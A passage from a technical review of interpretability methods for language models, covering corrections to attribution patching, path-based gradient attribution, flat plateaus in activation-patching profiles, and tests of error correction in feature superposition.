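One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.0001 on the original prompt, and patching raises it to 0.9. The weight follows a logistic curve as the token's score changes, so the starting slope predicts a rise of only about 0.001, nearly 800 times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the weights, takes less computation than two forward passes.

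The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total falls to almost zero. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute estimates. They highlight three neurons that were large false negatives before this correction. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it needs a different explanation.

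They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components. Ordinary attribution patching already beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and the corrected version usually did better. The missed components were a small minority. For attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model, on a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of blocking gradients, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

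### Path averages and faithful circuits

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies integrated gradients to the edges of a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation between two prompts by one gradient, computed at the component that receives the activation. The paper's method, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Five blends were enough, and the method uses the same five for every edge.

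EAP-IG also works with metrics for which a single gradient is uninformative. For example, the KL divergence from the model's original predictions has zero gradient at the original prompt, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG includes gradients away from that prompt, where they are generally non-zero.

EAP-IG does not have the completeness property of integrated gradients. The exact path integral multiplies the gradient at each point by the activation's rate of change there, while EAP-IG multiplies every gradient by the activation's overall change. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate as the embeddings move along the path, but nonlinear layers do not guarantee this. Interpolating between activations instead of embeddings avoids the mismatch, but Hanna and colleagues report that it is slower and performs only about as well.

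They tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". To test a circuit, they ran the original prompt but replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with those from the contrasting prompt. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original performance that remains, scaled so that 0 is the model's performance on the contrasting prompt and 1 is its performance on the original.

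EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task, but the size of the gap varied:

- On IOI, both levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference. Circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.
- When the task was to complete a range of years, EAP-IG led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- When the task was to name a capital's country, it led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.
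- When the task was to name a word's category, EAP's circuit was only about half faithful at 2,000 edges, while EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness.

EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, although its estimates were not better on every measure. Its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, and its top 50 or so edges overlapped more with the top edges by exact effect. But its total error was not consistently lower, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Most edges have little effect, so identifying the top edges more accurately was enough to improve the circuit.

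### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep, performed best across four tasks and models up to Llama 3.1 8B. In a 2025 shared task based on the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well. EAP-IG remains a common choice, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default.

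Its main competitor for speed is relevance patching, which keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network. In *RelP* (2025), its estimates on IOI were closer to exact patching than those of ordinary attribution patching, and its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients but took less compute to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a version on Llama 3.1 using Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where it ranked first on three tasks and second on the other two. Averaging along a path is therefore no longer clearly the best way to find a circuit.

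Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. The objection seems weaker for circuits, since a circuit is meant to describe how a particular network computes its output.

Zhang and Wang measured how accurately each method estimates the effect of patching individual components. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The path average uses ten points, and the last column uses Zhang and Wang's second-order correction in five steps.

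| Model and task | One gradient | Path average | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | not run | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | not run | 48.7 |

On IOI, both corrections help greatly in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B but only modestly in Pythia-410M. The second-order correction also helps greatly in Llama-3.1-8B. A second-order correction from the starting point alone can increase the error, as it did in Pythia-410M, where the error rose to 47.5%. The large errors on factual recall are puzzling, because with enough points the path average should equal the exact effect of the patch. Either the gradient changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or the estimates and the exact patches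 differ in some other way.

Zhang and Wang did not run the path average on the larger models because they estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. It needs this much compute because each attention head has its own path. EAP-IG needs much less because all edges share the same blended prompts.

Another option is to measure some of the effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that on a given prompt, the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components, adds the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and then uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the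 components with the largest estimates. Guided-AP also beat the path average and the second-order corrections at the settings tested.

Corrections learned on some prompts are less reliable on other prompts. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on indirect object identification (IOI) in one Qwen model.

### The choice of baseline

The attribution can change with the baseline, the input where the path starts. In the one-variable example, the attribution to $x = 2$ is 1 from a baseline of 0, zero from a baseline of 1, and 4 from a baseline of −3. A common baseline for images is all black. The pixels of a black ball match this baseline, so they get zero attribution even if the classifier recognises the ball. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values.

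Sundararajan and colleagues reply that blaming a cause always involves comparing it with its absence, so a baseline makes explicit a comparison that people usually leave unstated. They recommend a baseline that gives a neutral prediction, as a black image usually does. Another response is to average the attributions over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it still depends on which baselines are included.

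In a language model, the contrasting prompt acts as the baseline, and Mueller and colleagues note that it largely defines the task. If the contrasting prompt in IOI replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to explain why the model ranks the right name above a random one, not how it predicts names in general. Contrasting prompts are easy to write for templated sentences, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they are much harder to write for natural text or multi-step behaviour, so it argues for methods that don't need them.

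### Gradients picked up along the way

Even with fixed endpoints, the path affects how credit is divided between variables. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit. Changing one variable at a time gives all the credit to whichever changes last, and averaging over both orders gives each variable half. All these attributions satisfy completeness. In support of the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable variables with equal values.

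Like paths between activations, the straight line can pass through unnatural inputs. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) traces some of the noise in image attributions to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the line. It instead uses an adaptive path that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid picking up large gradients from unusual intermediate images. The noise affects how credit is divided among pixels or neurons, but not the total for a whole patched activation, which depends only on the endpoints.

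Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose an adaptive path for finding circuits in *EAP-GP*. For one edge in GPT-2 small on IOI, they found the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. They argue that these saturated stretches distort EAP-IG's scores. At each step, their method instead moves the activation in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the contrasting prompt. Across six datasets, it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods.

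An exact path integral is correct even when the output is flat along part of the path. In the one-variable example, the output is flat along half of the path, and integrated gradients still gives the right answer. With only five points, though, few may fall where the output changes, so adding points is an obvious alternative to changing the path. The adaptive method also multiplies its average gradient by the straight-line difference between the activations, even though its path bends, so completeness no longer holds. The evidence for its advantage is therefore the measured faithfulness of its circuits, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested only in GPT-2 models.

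## What inside a transformer produces flat regions and sharp boundaries?

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come mainly from the MLPs. Each layer makes the plateaus slightly flatter and the boundary between them slightly steeper, and the effect builds up with depth. The evidence comes from Shinkle and Heimersheim, who looked for the cause by elimination. A purely linear network would give a straight profile for any two prompts, so plateaus require nonlinear operations. In GPT-2, these are in the attention, the MLPs, and LayerNorm, which rescales the activation before each attention and MLP block. The trained weights matter too, since untrained networks have nearly straight profiles.

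### More layers, sharper boundaries

Shinkle and Heimersheim used prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They moved the last token's activation along an arc from one prompt to the other, and computed the profile at every later layer instead of only at the output. The jump developed gradually across layers, with the profile bending a little more at each one.

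They then varied the layer at which they patched, always measuring at the last of the model's 36 layers. The earlier they patched, the sharper the boundary. This could mean that the number of layers between the patch and the measurement matters, or that early layers have some special role. To separate the two explanations, they moved the patch and the measurement together, keeping the distance between them fixed.

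Both explanations were partly right. Boundaries were sharper with more layers in between, wherever those layers were in the model. With the number of layers fixed, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones, but plateaus still appeared when the patch came late in the model. All the layers seem to have much the same effect, with varying strength.

### Freezing the attention and the MLPs

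To find out which part of each layer was responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim *froze* one part at a time. At every layer, they replaced the attention output with its average over all the points on the path, so it no longer varied along the path and could not contribute to the shape of the profile. The profile hardly changed. When they froze the MLPs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

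Freezing the MLPs also removes most of the changes that attention in later layers would respond to, so the effect of freezing them doesn't by itself show whether attention helps produce plateaus when the MLPs are working normally. The small effect of freezing attention is better evidence that attention contributes little.

Attention could still produce plateaus in other cases, because its softmax can saturate. When only the last token's activation changes, that token's attention scores for earlier tokens change roughly linearly along the path. Its score for itself changes quadratically, because the activation determines both the query and the key in Shinkle and Heimersheim's model. The softmax can turn either kind of change into a jump in the attention weights.

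Attention had little opportunity to do this in the test prompts. They were short, and predicting the next word did not appear to require choosing between several earlier tokens. Attention might matter more in a task like the one with Mary and John, where the model has to pick one of two names. Shinkle and Heimersheim also show results for only a few prompt pairs and concentrate on one with a clear jump. Finlayson and colleagues' speed profiles of other models provide some support, since low-speed regions appeared even when the only context was a beginning-of-sequence marker.

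### A model without LayerNorm

LayerNorm is a plausible cause of the sharp boundaries because the residual stream gets shorter near them, and LayerNorm divides by the activation's spread, which is closely related to its length. If an activation becomes 20% shorter, the same small sideways change has a 25% larger effect on LayerNorm's output.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested LayerNorm's role using a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation and then trained the model further to recover its performance. The profiles were almost the same as the original model's but slightly less sharp, possibly because the extra training had not fully restored performance.

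Plateaus can therefore exist without LayerNorm. But the modified model started from weights that had been trained with it, and the MLPs may have taken over its role during the extra training. A model trained without LayerNorm from the beginning would be a cleaner test.

### How sensitive the MLPs are along the path

The Frobenius norms of the MLPs' Jacobians spiked at the boundary, which means the MLPs were more sensitive there. This is consistent with the MLPs producing the boundary. The spike was wide in early layers and narrow in later ones.

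Earlier layers pull most of the points on the path toward one endpoint or the other, so only a few points are still near the boundary when they reach the later layers. The sensitive zone therefore covers a smaller part of the original path, even if the later MLPs do not have narrower sensitive zones themselves.

The norm is only indirect evidence of what an MLP does to the path. The MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so a short step $\delta$ becomes

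$$\delta + J_m\delta,$$

where $J_m$ is the Jacobian of the MLP together with any LayerNorm before it. The step grows if $J_m\delta$ points the same way as $\delta$, and it shrinks if $J_m\delta$ is a small vector pointing the opposite way. A large Frobenius norm is compatible with both, and also with an MLP that responds strongly to other directions and ignores this one. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the step might be a better measure. Their separate measurements of the distance between successive points do show that the path stretches at the boundary.

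The formula also shows that a normalized profile can have a plateau even if no layer shrinks differences. If the MLPs lengthen steps in the middle of the path and leave steps near the endpoints unchanged, the ends become flat relative to the total change.

### How mild effects compound

A stretch too small to notice in one layer can produce a clear jump after many. Suppose every layer stretches the middle tenth of the path 1.1 times as much as the rest. After $n$ layers, the middle has stretched $1.1^n$ times as much:

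| Layers | Stretch of the middle relative to the rest | Share of the total change in the middle tenth | Slope in the middle tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 35 | 28 | 76% | 7.6 |

The last row corresponds to patching after the first layer of GPT-2 Large, which leaves 35 layers. A modest effect per layer can produce even the steepest profiles. Janiak and colleagues found slopes above 10 in Qwen2-0.5B, where 23 layers follow the patch. If the boundary covers a twentieth of the path, a relative stretch of about 1.14 per layer is enough to reach a slope of 10. Compounding across layers may also help explain why Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference between the speed profiles of real and synthetic activations after a single layer.

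These numbers are illustrative. Real layers differ in how much they stretch the path and where they stretch it. Their Jacobians also multiply as matrices, so two layers' effects compound only if the second responds to the direction that the first has stretched.

The fixed factor also ignores the pull toward the endpoints. A slightly more realistic example describes each layer by the same curve, which takes a point at position $x$ on the path to

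$$f(x) = x - \frac{0.05}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi x).$$

This curve stretches the path by 5% at the midpoint and shrinks it by 5% at the ends. After 35 layers, the slope is 5.5 at the midpoint and 0.17 at the ends. A point that started a quarter of the way along the path ends up about 5% of the way along. Shinkle and Heimersheim used a similar stack of identical, gently curved layers to illustrate their explanation and obtained a profile much like those of GPT-2 Large. They acknowledge that the curves of real layers may vary more.

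### Plateaus and linear regions

An older way to divide up a network's activation space uses *linear regions*, or *polytopes*, within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed polytopes as a basis for interpretability. Plateaus appear to be much larger than individual polytopes.

Janiak and colleagues compared linear regions with the flat regions of the output by counting gate sign changes in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. A gate is a unit in the MLP that controls how much of another unit's signal passes through. Qwen2's gates change smoothly, so the model has no exact linear regions, but a change in a gate's sign is roughly equivalent to a ReLU switching on or off. They compared each gate's sign at the two ends of paths where the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Typically, hundreds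 or thousands of the 4,864 gates had changed sign.

They call this a weak lower bound on the number of cell boundaries crossed. It leaves out the other 23 layers, and it misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

However, comparing the gates at the two endpoints does not show where on the path they switched. The last layer's input should barely move on a plateau, so most of that layer's gates probably switch during the jump. The count is therefore good evidence that a path with one jump crosses many cells, but weaker evidence that each plateau contains many. A more direct test would count switches at each step in the first layer after the patch, where the input moves more steadily.

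### Why counting cells does not measure sensitivity

The number of cells on a path says little about how much the output changes. In an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the Jacobian is

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i w_i^\top,$$

where $w_i$ contains the input weights of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its output weights. The Jacobian is constant within a cell because the set of active units is fixed. Crossing into the next cell usually adds or removes one term. That term can be large or tiny, and it can raise the sensitivity or lower it. A unit whose output weights are all zero can switch without any effect.

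The number of cells a path crosses doesn't determine how sharply the output changes. The earlier profile with a jump has a slope of 0.1, then 9.1, then 0.1 again, and a ReLU network could produce it on a path that crosses only two cell boundaries. A path on which the slope alternates a thousand times between 0.99 and 1.01 crosses far more boundaries, but its profile is almost straight.

The predicted class can change even without a switch. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) searched for decision boundaries within the linear regions around 1,000 test points and found that one region can contain several predicted classes. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. The network is a linear function within a region, but the class with the largest output can still change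 as the input moves.

Cell counts also depend on network size. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) found that larger networks trained on the same data had more linear regions, but not necessarily more linear pieces in their decision boundaries. A larger model could therefore have many more cells per plateau without having more complicated plateaus.

### Where the switches gather

The locations of the switches are more informative than their total number. Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded which units in each MLP of GPT-2 Large had a positive output at each step along the path. They counted how many units changed between consecutive steps and divided this count by the distance the MLP's input had moved. Without this division, the boundary would show more switches simply because the MLP's input moves farther per step there.

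The density of switches had a medium-sized peak at the plateau boundary in most layers, except for the pair with a nearly straight profile. GPT-2's units switch gradually, so these counts are only a rough equivalent of linear regions. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest repeating the experiment on the OPT models, which use ReLU.

Classifiers have a similar pattern. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk counted the exact number of linear regions in equal-sized two-dimensional areas late in training. Two areas near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two areas away from it contained 32,018 and 33,273.

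Humayun and colleagues also track this during training with a measure called *local complexity*. They surround a data point with a small frame of points, pass the frame through the network, and count the units that are on for some of those points and off for others. The count falls, rises, and then falls again. They call the second fall *region migration*, because the switching boundaries move away from the data. This second fall often comes long after accuracy has levelled off, and the network becomes more resistant to adversarial attacks at about the same time.

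Language models show region migration too. In Pythia-1.4B, Fahradyan and colleagues found that local complexity fell during training as massive activations grew and as predictions became more robust to adversarial changes in the token embeddings. Zeroing the largest coordinates, which had made predictions less robust, also raised local complexity:

| Model | Local complexity, unchanged | Largest coordinates zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed |
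|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare (4 zeroed) | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M (6 zeroed) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Massive activations help keep switching boundaries away from real activations, which may help make plateaus flat. This explanation may not generalise, because some models, such as LLaMA 2, do not have massive activations at every token. Fahradyan and colleagues also measured only small neighbourhoods around individual inputs, not paths between them.

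An observation in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* seems to conflict with this picture. The paper describes an apparent "repulsive force", in its plots of small networks, between the decision boundary and the boundaries where individual units switch. A ReLU network's decision boundary can bend only where it meets a switching boundary, so keeping them apart would keep the decision boundary simple. The two findings may be compatible if many switching boundaries run alongside the decision boundary without crossing it, but neither establishes this.

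### Stretching near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured sensitivity itself instead of counting switches. Their expansion factor for small volumes is

$$\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)},$$

which is the product of the Jacobian's singular values. The Frobenius norm adds up the squares of the same values, so the two can disagree. A layer that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another leaves volumes unchanged but has a larger Frobenius norm than a layer that changes nothing. When a layer has fewer units than the input has numbers, they multiply only the non-zero singular values.

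They applied this measure to paths between images. In a network with one hidden layer, the expansion along a path from a handwritten 7 to a 6 had no clear structure before training. During training, it grew near the middle of the path, roughly where the predicted digit changed, and stayed relatively small near the two real images. In a plane through images of a 7, a 6 and a 1, it was large near the center, where several decision boundaries meet.

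A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, both with ReLU units and with the smoother units used in GPT-2. The expansion was also large near boundaries that the network had misplaced, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class. The increase in sensitivity therefore follows the network's own decision boundaries and is not a side effect of blending images.

A classifier's output has to change somewhere between a horse and a frog, so some sensitivity at the output near the decision boundary is unavoidable. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured hidden layers, which makes their result more informative. They also found that the contrast between the most and least expanded parts of a path grew with depth, from its smallest after the first of the ResNet's four blocks to its largest after the last. The boundaries in GPT-2 Large similarly sharpen from layer to layer.

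The effect also appeared in a network trained without class labels, using a method called Barlow Twins, near the decision boundaries of a simple classifier added afterwards. A network trained with SimCLR, another method that does not use labels, showed no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SimCLR normalizes its features, which may make ordinary distances between them a poor measure. They do not settle whether expansion near boundaries generally helps a network to generalize, and note that it could make a network too sensitive to small changes.

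Related evidence from language models concerns distances between real activations rather than responses to a path. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared the hidden states that six models produce for different numbers. The hidden states for numbers with different digit counts, such as 99 and 100, were further apart than the difference in the numbers' size would predict. This held at each of the main layers tested in all six models. A constant added at the boundary described the extra distance better than a stretching of the existing distances did. Numbers with different digit counts also look different as text, so part of the gap may come from how they are written rather than from the later layers.

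## Do flat regions show that networks correct errors in their features?

Flat regions alone do not show that a network corrects errors in its features, because any network that treats slightly different inputs correctly should have them. A more specific test compares a perturbation spread over several features with an equally large one along a single feature. A network that corrects errors should tolerate the first better. Experiments on six language models found such a difference, but it is small and other mechanisms could produce it.

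### Why tightly packed features would need error correction

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe an activation as a sum of feature directions,

$$a = \sum_k f_k\,\phi_k ,$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if feature $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of $a$ with a fixed vector, and the result should be close to $f_k$. In superposition the directions $\phi_k$ are not all at right angles, so each active feature slightly changes the readings of the others, an effect known as *interference*.

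Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put the typical size of interference at around $\sqrt{k/d}$ when $k$ features with random directions are active in $d$ dimensions. Heimersheim and Mendel assume about a hundred active features. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, that gives interference of roughly 0.36, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature.

The networks that Hänni and colleagues construct compute logical operations, such as whether two features are both present. Each layer works from the noisy output of the one before, so the errors could grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, they insert an error-correcting layer after every computing layer. It rounds the input of each neuron to a whole number with a staircase function, whose step from 0 to 1 is

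$$\mathrm{round}(x) = 3\left[\max\left(0,\,x-\tfrac13\right)-\max\left(0,\,x-\tfrac23\right)\right].$$

The function is flat at 0 up to 1/3, rises with a slope of 3 up to 2/3, and is then flat at 1, so an input of 0.2 becomes 0 and an input of 0.9 becomes 1. A response profile that crosses from one plateau to another has a similar shape.

Rounding also affects concentrated and spread-out perturbations differently. The layer writes each feature to its own random group of neurons. If a perturbation of length $t$ points along one inactive feature, that feature's neurons receive an input of size $t$, ignoring interference and overlaps between groups, and the output starts to change at $t = 0.33$. If the same length is split evenly between two features at right angles, each group receives $t/\sqrt{2}$, so the output starts to change at $t = 0.47$. With $n$ features, the threshold is $t = \sqrt{n}/3$.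 The layer therefore removes noise spread thinly over many features but responds to a real change in one of them.

With these layers, a network of width $d$ can compute on roughly $d^{1.5}$ features at every step. The proof shows that error correction is sufficient for this, but not that every network computing in superposition must have it. It also assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once.

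### Plateaus without superposition

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small because this theory seemed to predict them. Hänni and colleagues call the result only "weak evidence" for error correction. A commenter on the 2024 report argued that the model would produce the same results without any superposition, simply because it behaves correctly on real inputs and reads information from particular directions.

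Correct behaviour would explain the plateaus. Suppose a model answers the same exam question after seeing different sets of worked examples. The activations will be similar but not identical, and if the model is right every time, its output can't change much between them. So the output should be stable around real activations, but training doesn't require it to be as stable around synthetic ones.

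If the model reads from particular directions, that would explain why some perturbations have more effect than others. A step along one of these directions changes the value read from it by the full length of the step, while a random step of the same length barely changes any one value.

Heimersheim agreed that the plateaus don't distinguish a network with superposition from one without it. He had assumed superposition and wanted to test the theory's account of error correction. But he argued that correct behaviour doesn't explain how a model stays insensitive to perturbations. A large gap between the top answer and the rest might keep the top answer the same, but the probabilities would still shift and the KL divergence would rise. Based on his late-layer test, described earlier, he thought it unlikely that final steps such as the softmax caused the plateaus. He concluded that the layers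 in between must correct errors in some way, though not necessarily in the way the theory describes.

The two positions are compatible. The commenter explains why training would reward a stable output, and Heimersheim asks what mechanism makes it stable. But if "error correction" means any mechanism that damps small changes, the term does little more than restate that there is a plateau. Evidence for the theory has to come from a prediction that doesn't follow from general stability.

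In the same report, Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that a perturbation along a single feature direction would leave the plateau sooner than one along a mixture of that direction and another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this two years later.

### Splitting a perturbation between two concepts

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made candidate features from matched pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each feature, they took at least 30 pairs and averaged the difference between the two prompts' activations. They call the result a *contrastive direction*. They made 33 of these: 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and honesty, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages.

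They then rotated activations toward each direction at constant length, as described earlier, and toward mixtures of two directions. For perpendicular unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, the mixtures are

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,d_1 + \sin\varphi\,d_2 ,$$

with $\varphi$ running from 0° to 90°, so that 45° is an even mixture. Making two overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent, so the researchers kept only the 318 pairs, out of 528, with a cosine below 0.1.

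For each mixture they recorded the *plateau-breaking angle*, the smallest rotation at which the response passes a threshold. The response is the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The threshold is half the smaller of two values, the largest response to $d_1$ alone and the largest response to $d_2$ alone. They had first tried one threshold for all pairs, but the least sensitive directions never reached it, because sensitivity differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70 when measured with KL divergence.

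If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the angles $\alpha(\varphi)$ for the mixtures should satisfy

$$\sin\alpha(\varphi) = \left[\left(\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p\right]^{-1/p} .$$

This curve is a *superellipse* when each axis is divided by the sine for its direction, $\sin\alpha_1$ or $\sin\alpha_2$. This scaling removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so the exponent $p$ describes only how mixtures compare with pure directions. At $p = 2$ the curve is a circle, so splitting a perturbation between the two directions doesn't change how large it must be to leave the plateau. As $p$ increases, the curve bulges toward a square, and mixtures must be larger to leave the plateau.

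When the two directions are equally sensitive, the exponent translates directly into a distance. For an even mixture, $\cos\varphi = \sin\varphi = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the two terms are equal and

$$\frac{\sin\alpha(45°)}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}.$$

An even mixture therefore needs about 5% more at $p = 2.3$ and 12% more at $p = 3$. The upper limit is 41%, the increase from 0.33 to 0.47 in the idealised rounding layer.

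### The exponents in language models

For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, $p$ was 2.40, and the measured points deviated from the fitted curve by 1.2% on average. The researchers also checked that mixing these directions makes sense by steering the model with them. Steering toward poverty produced text about poor people, steering toward femininity produced text about women, and steering toward the mixture produced text about a homeless woman.

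They repeated the test with SAE latents and with vectors found by MELBO, the search for large responses described earlier. For comparison, they used three kinds of direction that should not be features:

- isotropic random directions
- principal components, the axes along which real activations vary most
- averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations

The last control has the same origin as the contrastive directions but no shared concept. The table gives the results, and its final column is calculated from the mean exponent.

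| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra sine for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

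High variance alone does not raise the exponent, since the principal component controls have high variance and an exponent close to 2. The random difference controls show that averaging real differences is not enough either. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the intervals of all three controls.

The effect is modest even for contrastive directions. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, an even mixture breaks it at about 32° when $p = 2.42$. If the network had a fully independent threshold for each direction, the mixture would not break the plateau until 45°.

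Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated 40 contrastive pairs gradually toward random directions, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This steady fall makes it less likely that the result depends on a few unusual pairs or on the fitting procedure, which stayed the same throughout.

For contrastive directions, the exponent stayed above 2 under every change they tried. They perturbed later layers, measured at earlier ones, halved and doubled the threshold, and added vectors instead of rotating. They also used cosine distance and KL divergence, and took the starting activations from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from computer code. Mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63 across these variations and across six models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested only contrastive directions in models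 other than Gemma-2-9B, so the SAE result comes from that model alone, and the replication does not show whether the controls would stay near 2 in the other five.

### Why tiny perturbations cannot show this

A Jacobian measurement could not have found the effect. For a tiny step, the squared L2 response, $\varepsilon^2\|Ju\|_2^2$, is a quadratic form in the direction $u$. For a mixture of two perpendicular directions, it becomes

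$$\varepsilon^2\left[\cos^2\varphi\,\|Jd_1\|_2^2 + \sin^2\varphi\,\|Jd_2\|_2^2 + 2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,(Jd_1)\cdot(Jd_2)\right].$$

If the two responses are at right angles, the last term is zero and $p$ is exactly 2. Otherwise, the network can respond less to an even mixture of $d_1$ and $d_2$ than to either pure direction, but it then responds more to the mixture of $d_1$ and $-d_2$, because the squared responses to the two mixtures always have the same sum as those to the two pure directions. Small steps therefore can't show a network being less sensitive to both mixtures than to either feature. KL divergence has the same limitation, because it is also a quadratic form for small steps.

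Larger isotropic noise would also fail to reveal the effect, because it almost never points along a chosen feature or a mixture of two, so the test requires both finite steps and chosen directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give a related reason why $p = 2$ does not suit a network with many features. A quadratic form has at most as many sensitive axes as the activation has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of feature directions. A strong feature can also prevent a weaker one from being a local peak of sensitivity. Suppose two features at right angles have squared responses of 4 and 1. Their even mixture has a squared response of 2.5, so the network responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. With $p$ above 2, turning slightly from the weaker feature toward the stronger one reduces the response, so each feature is a local peak, however much they differ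 in strength.

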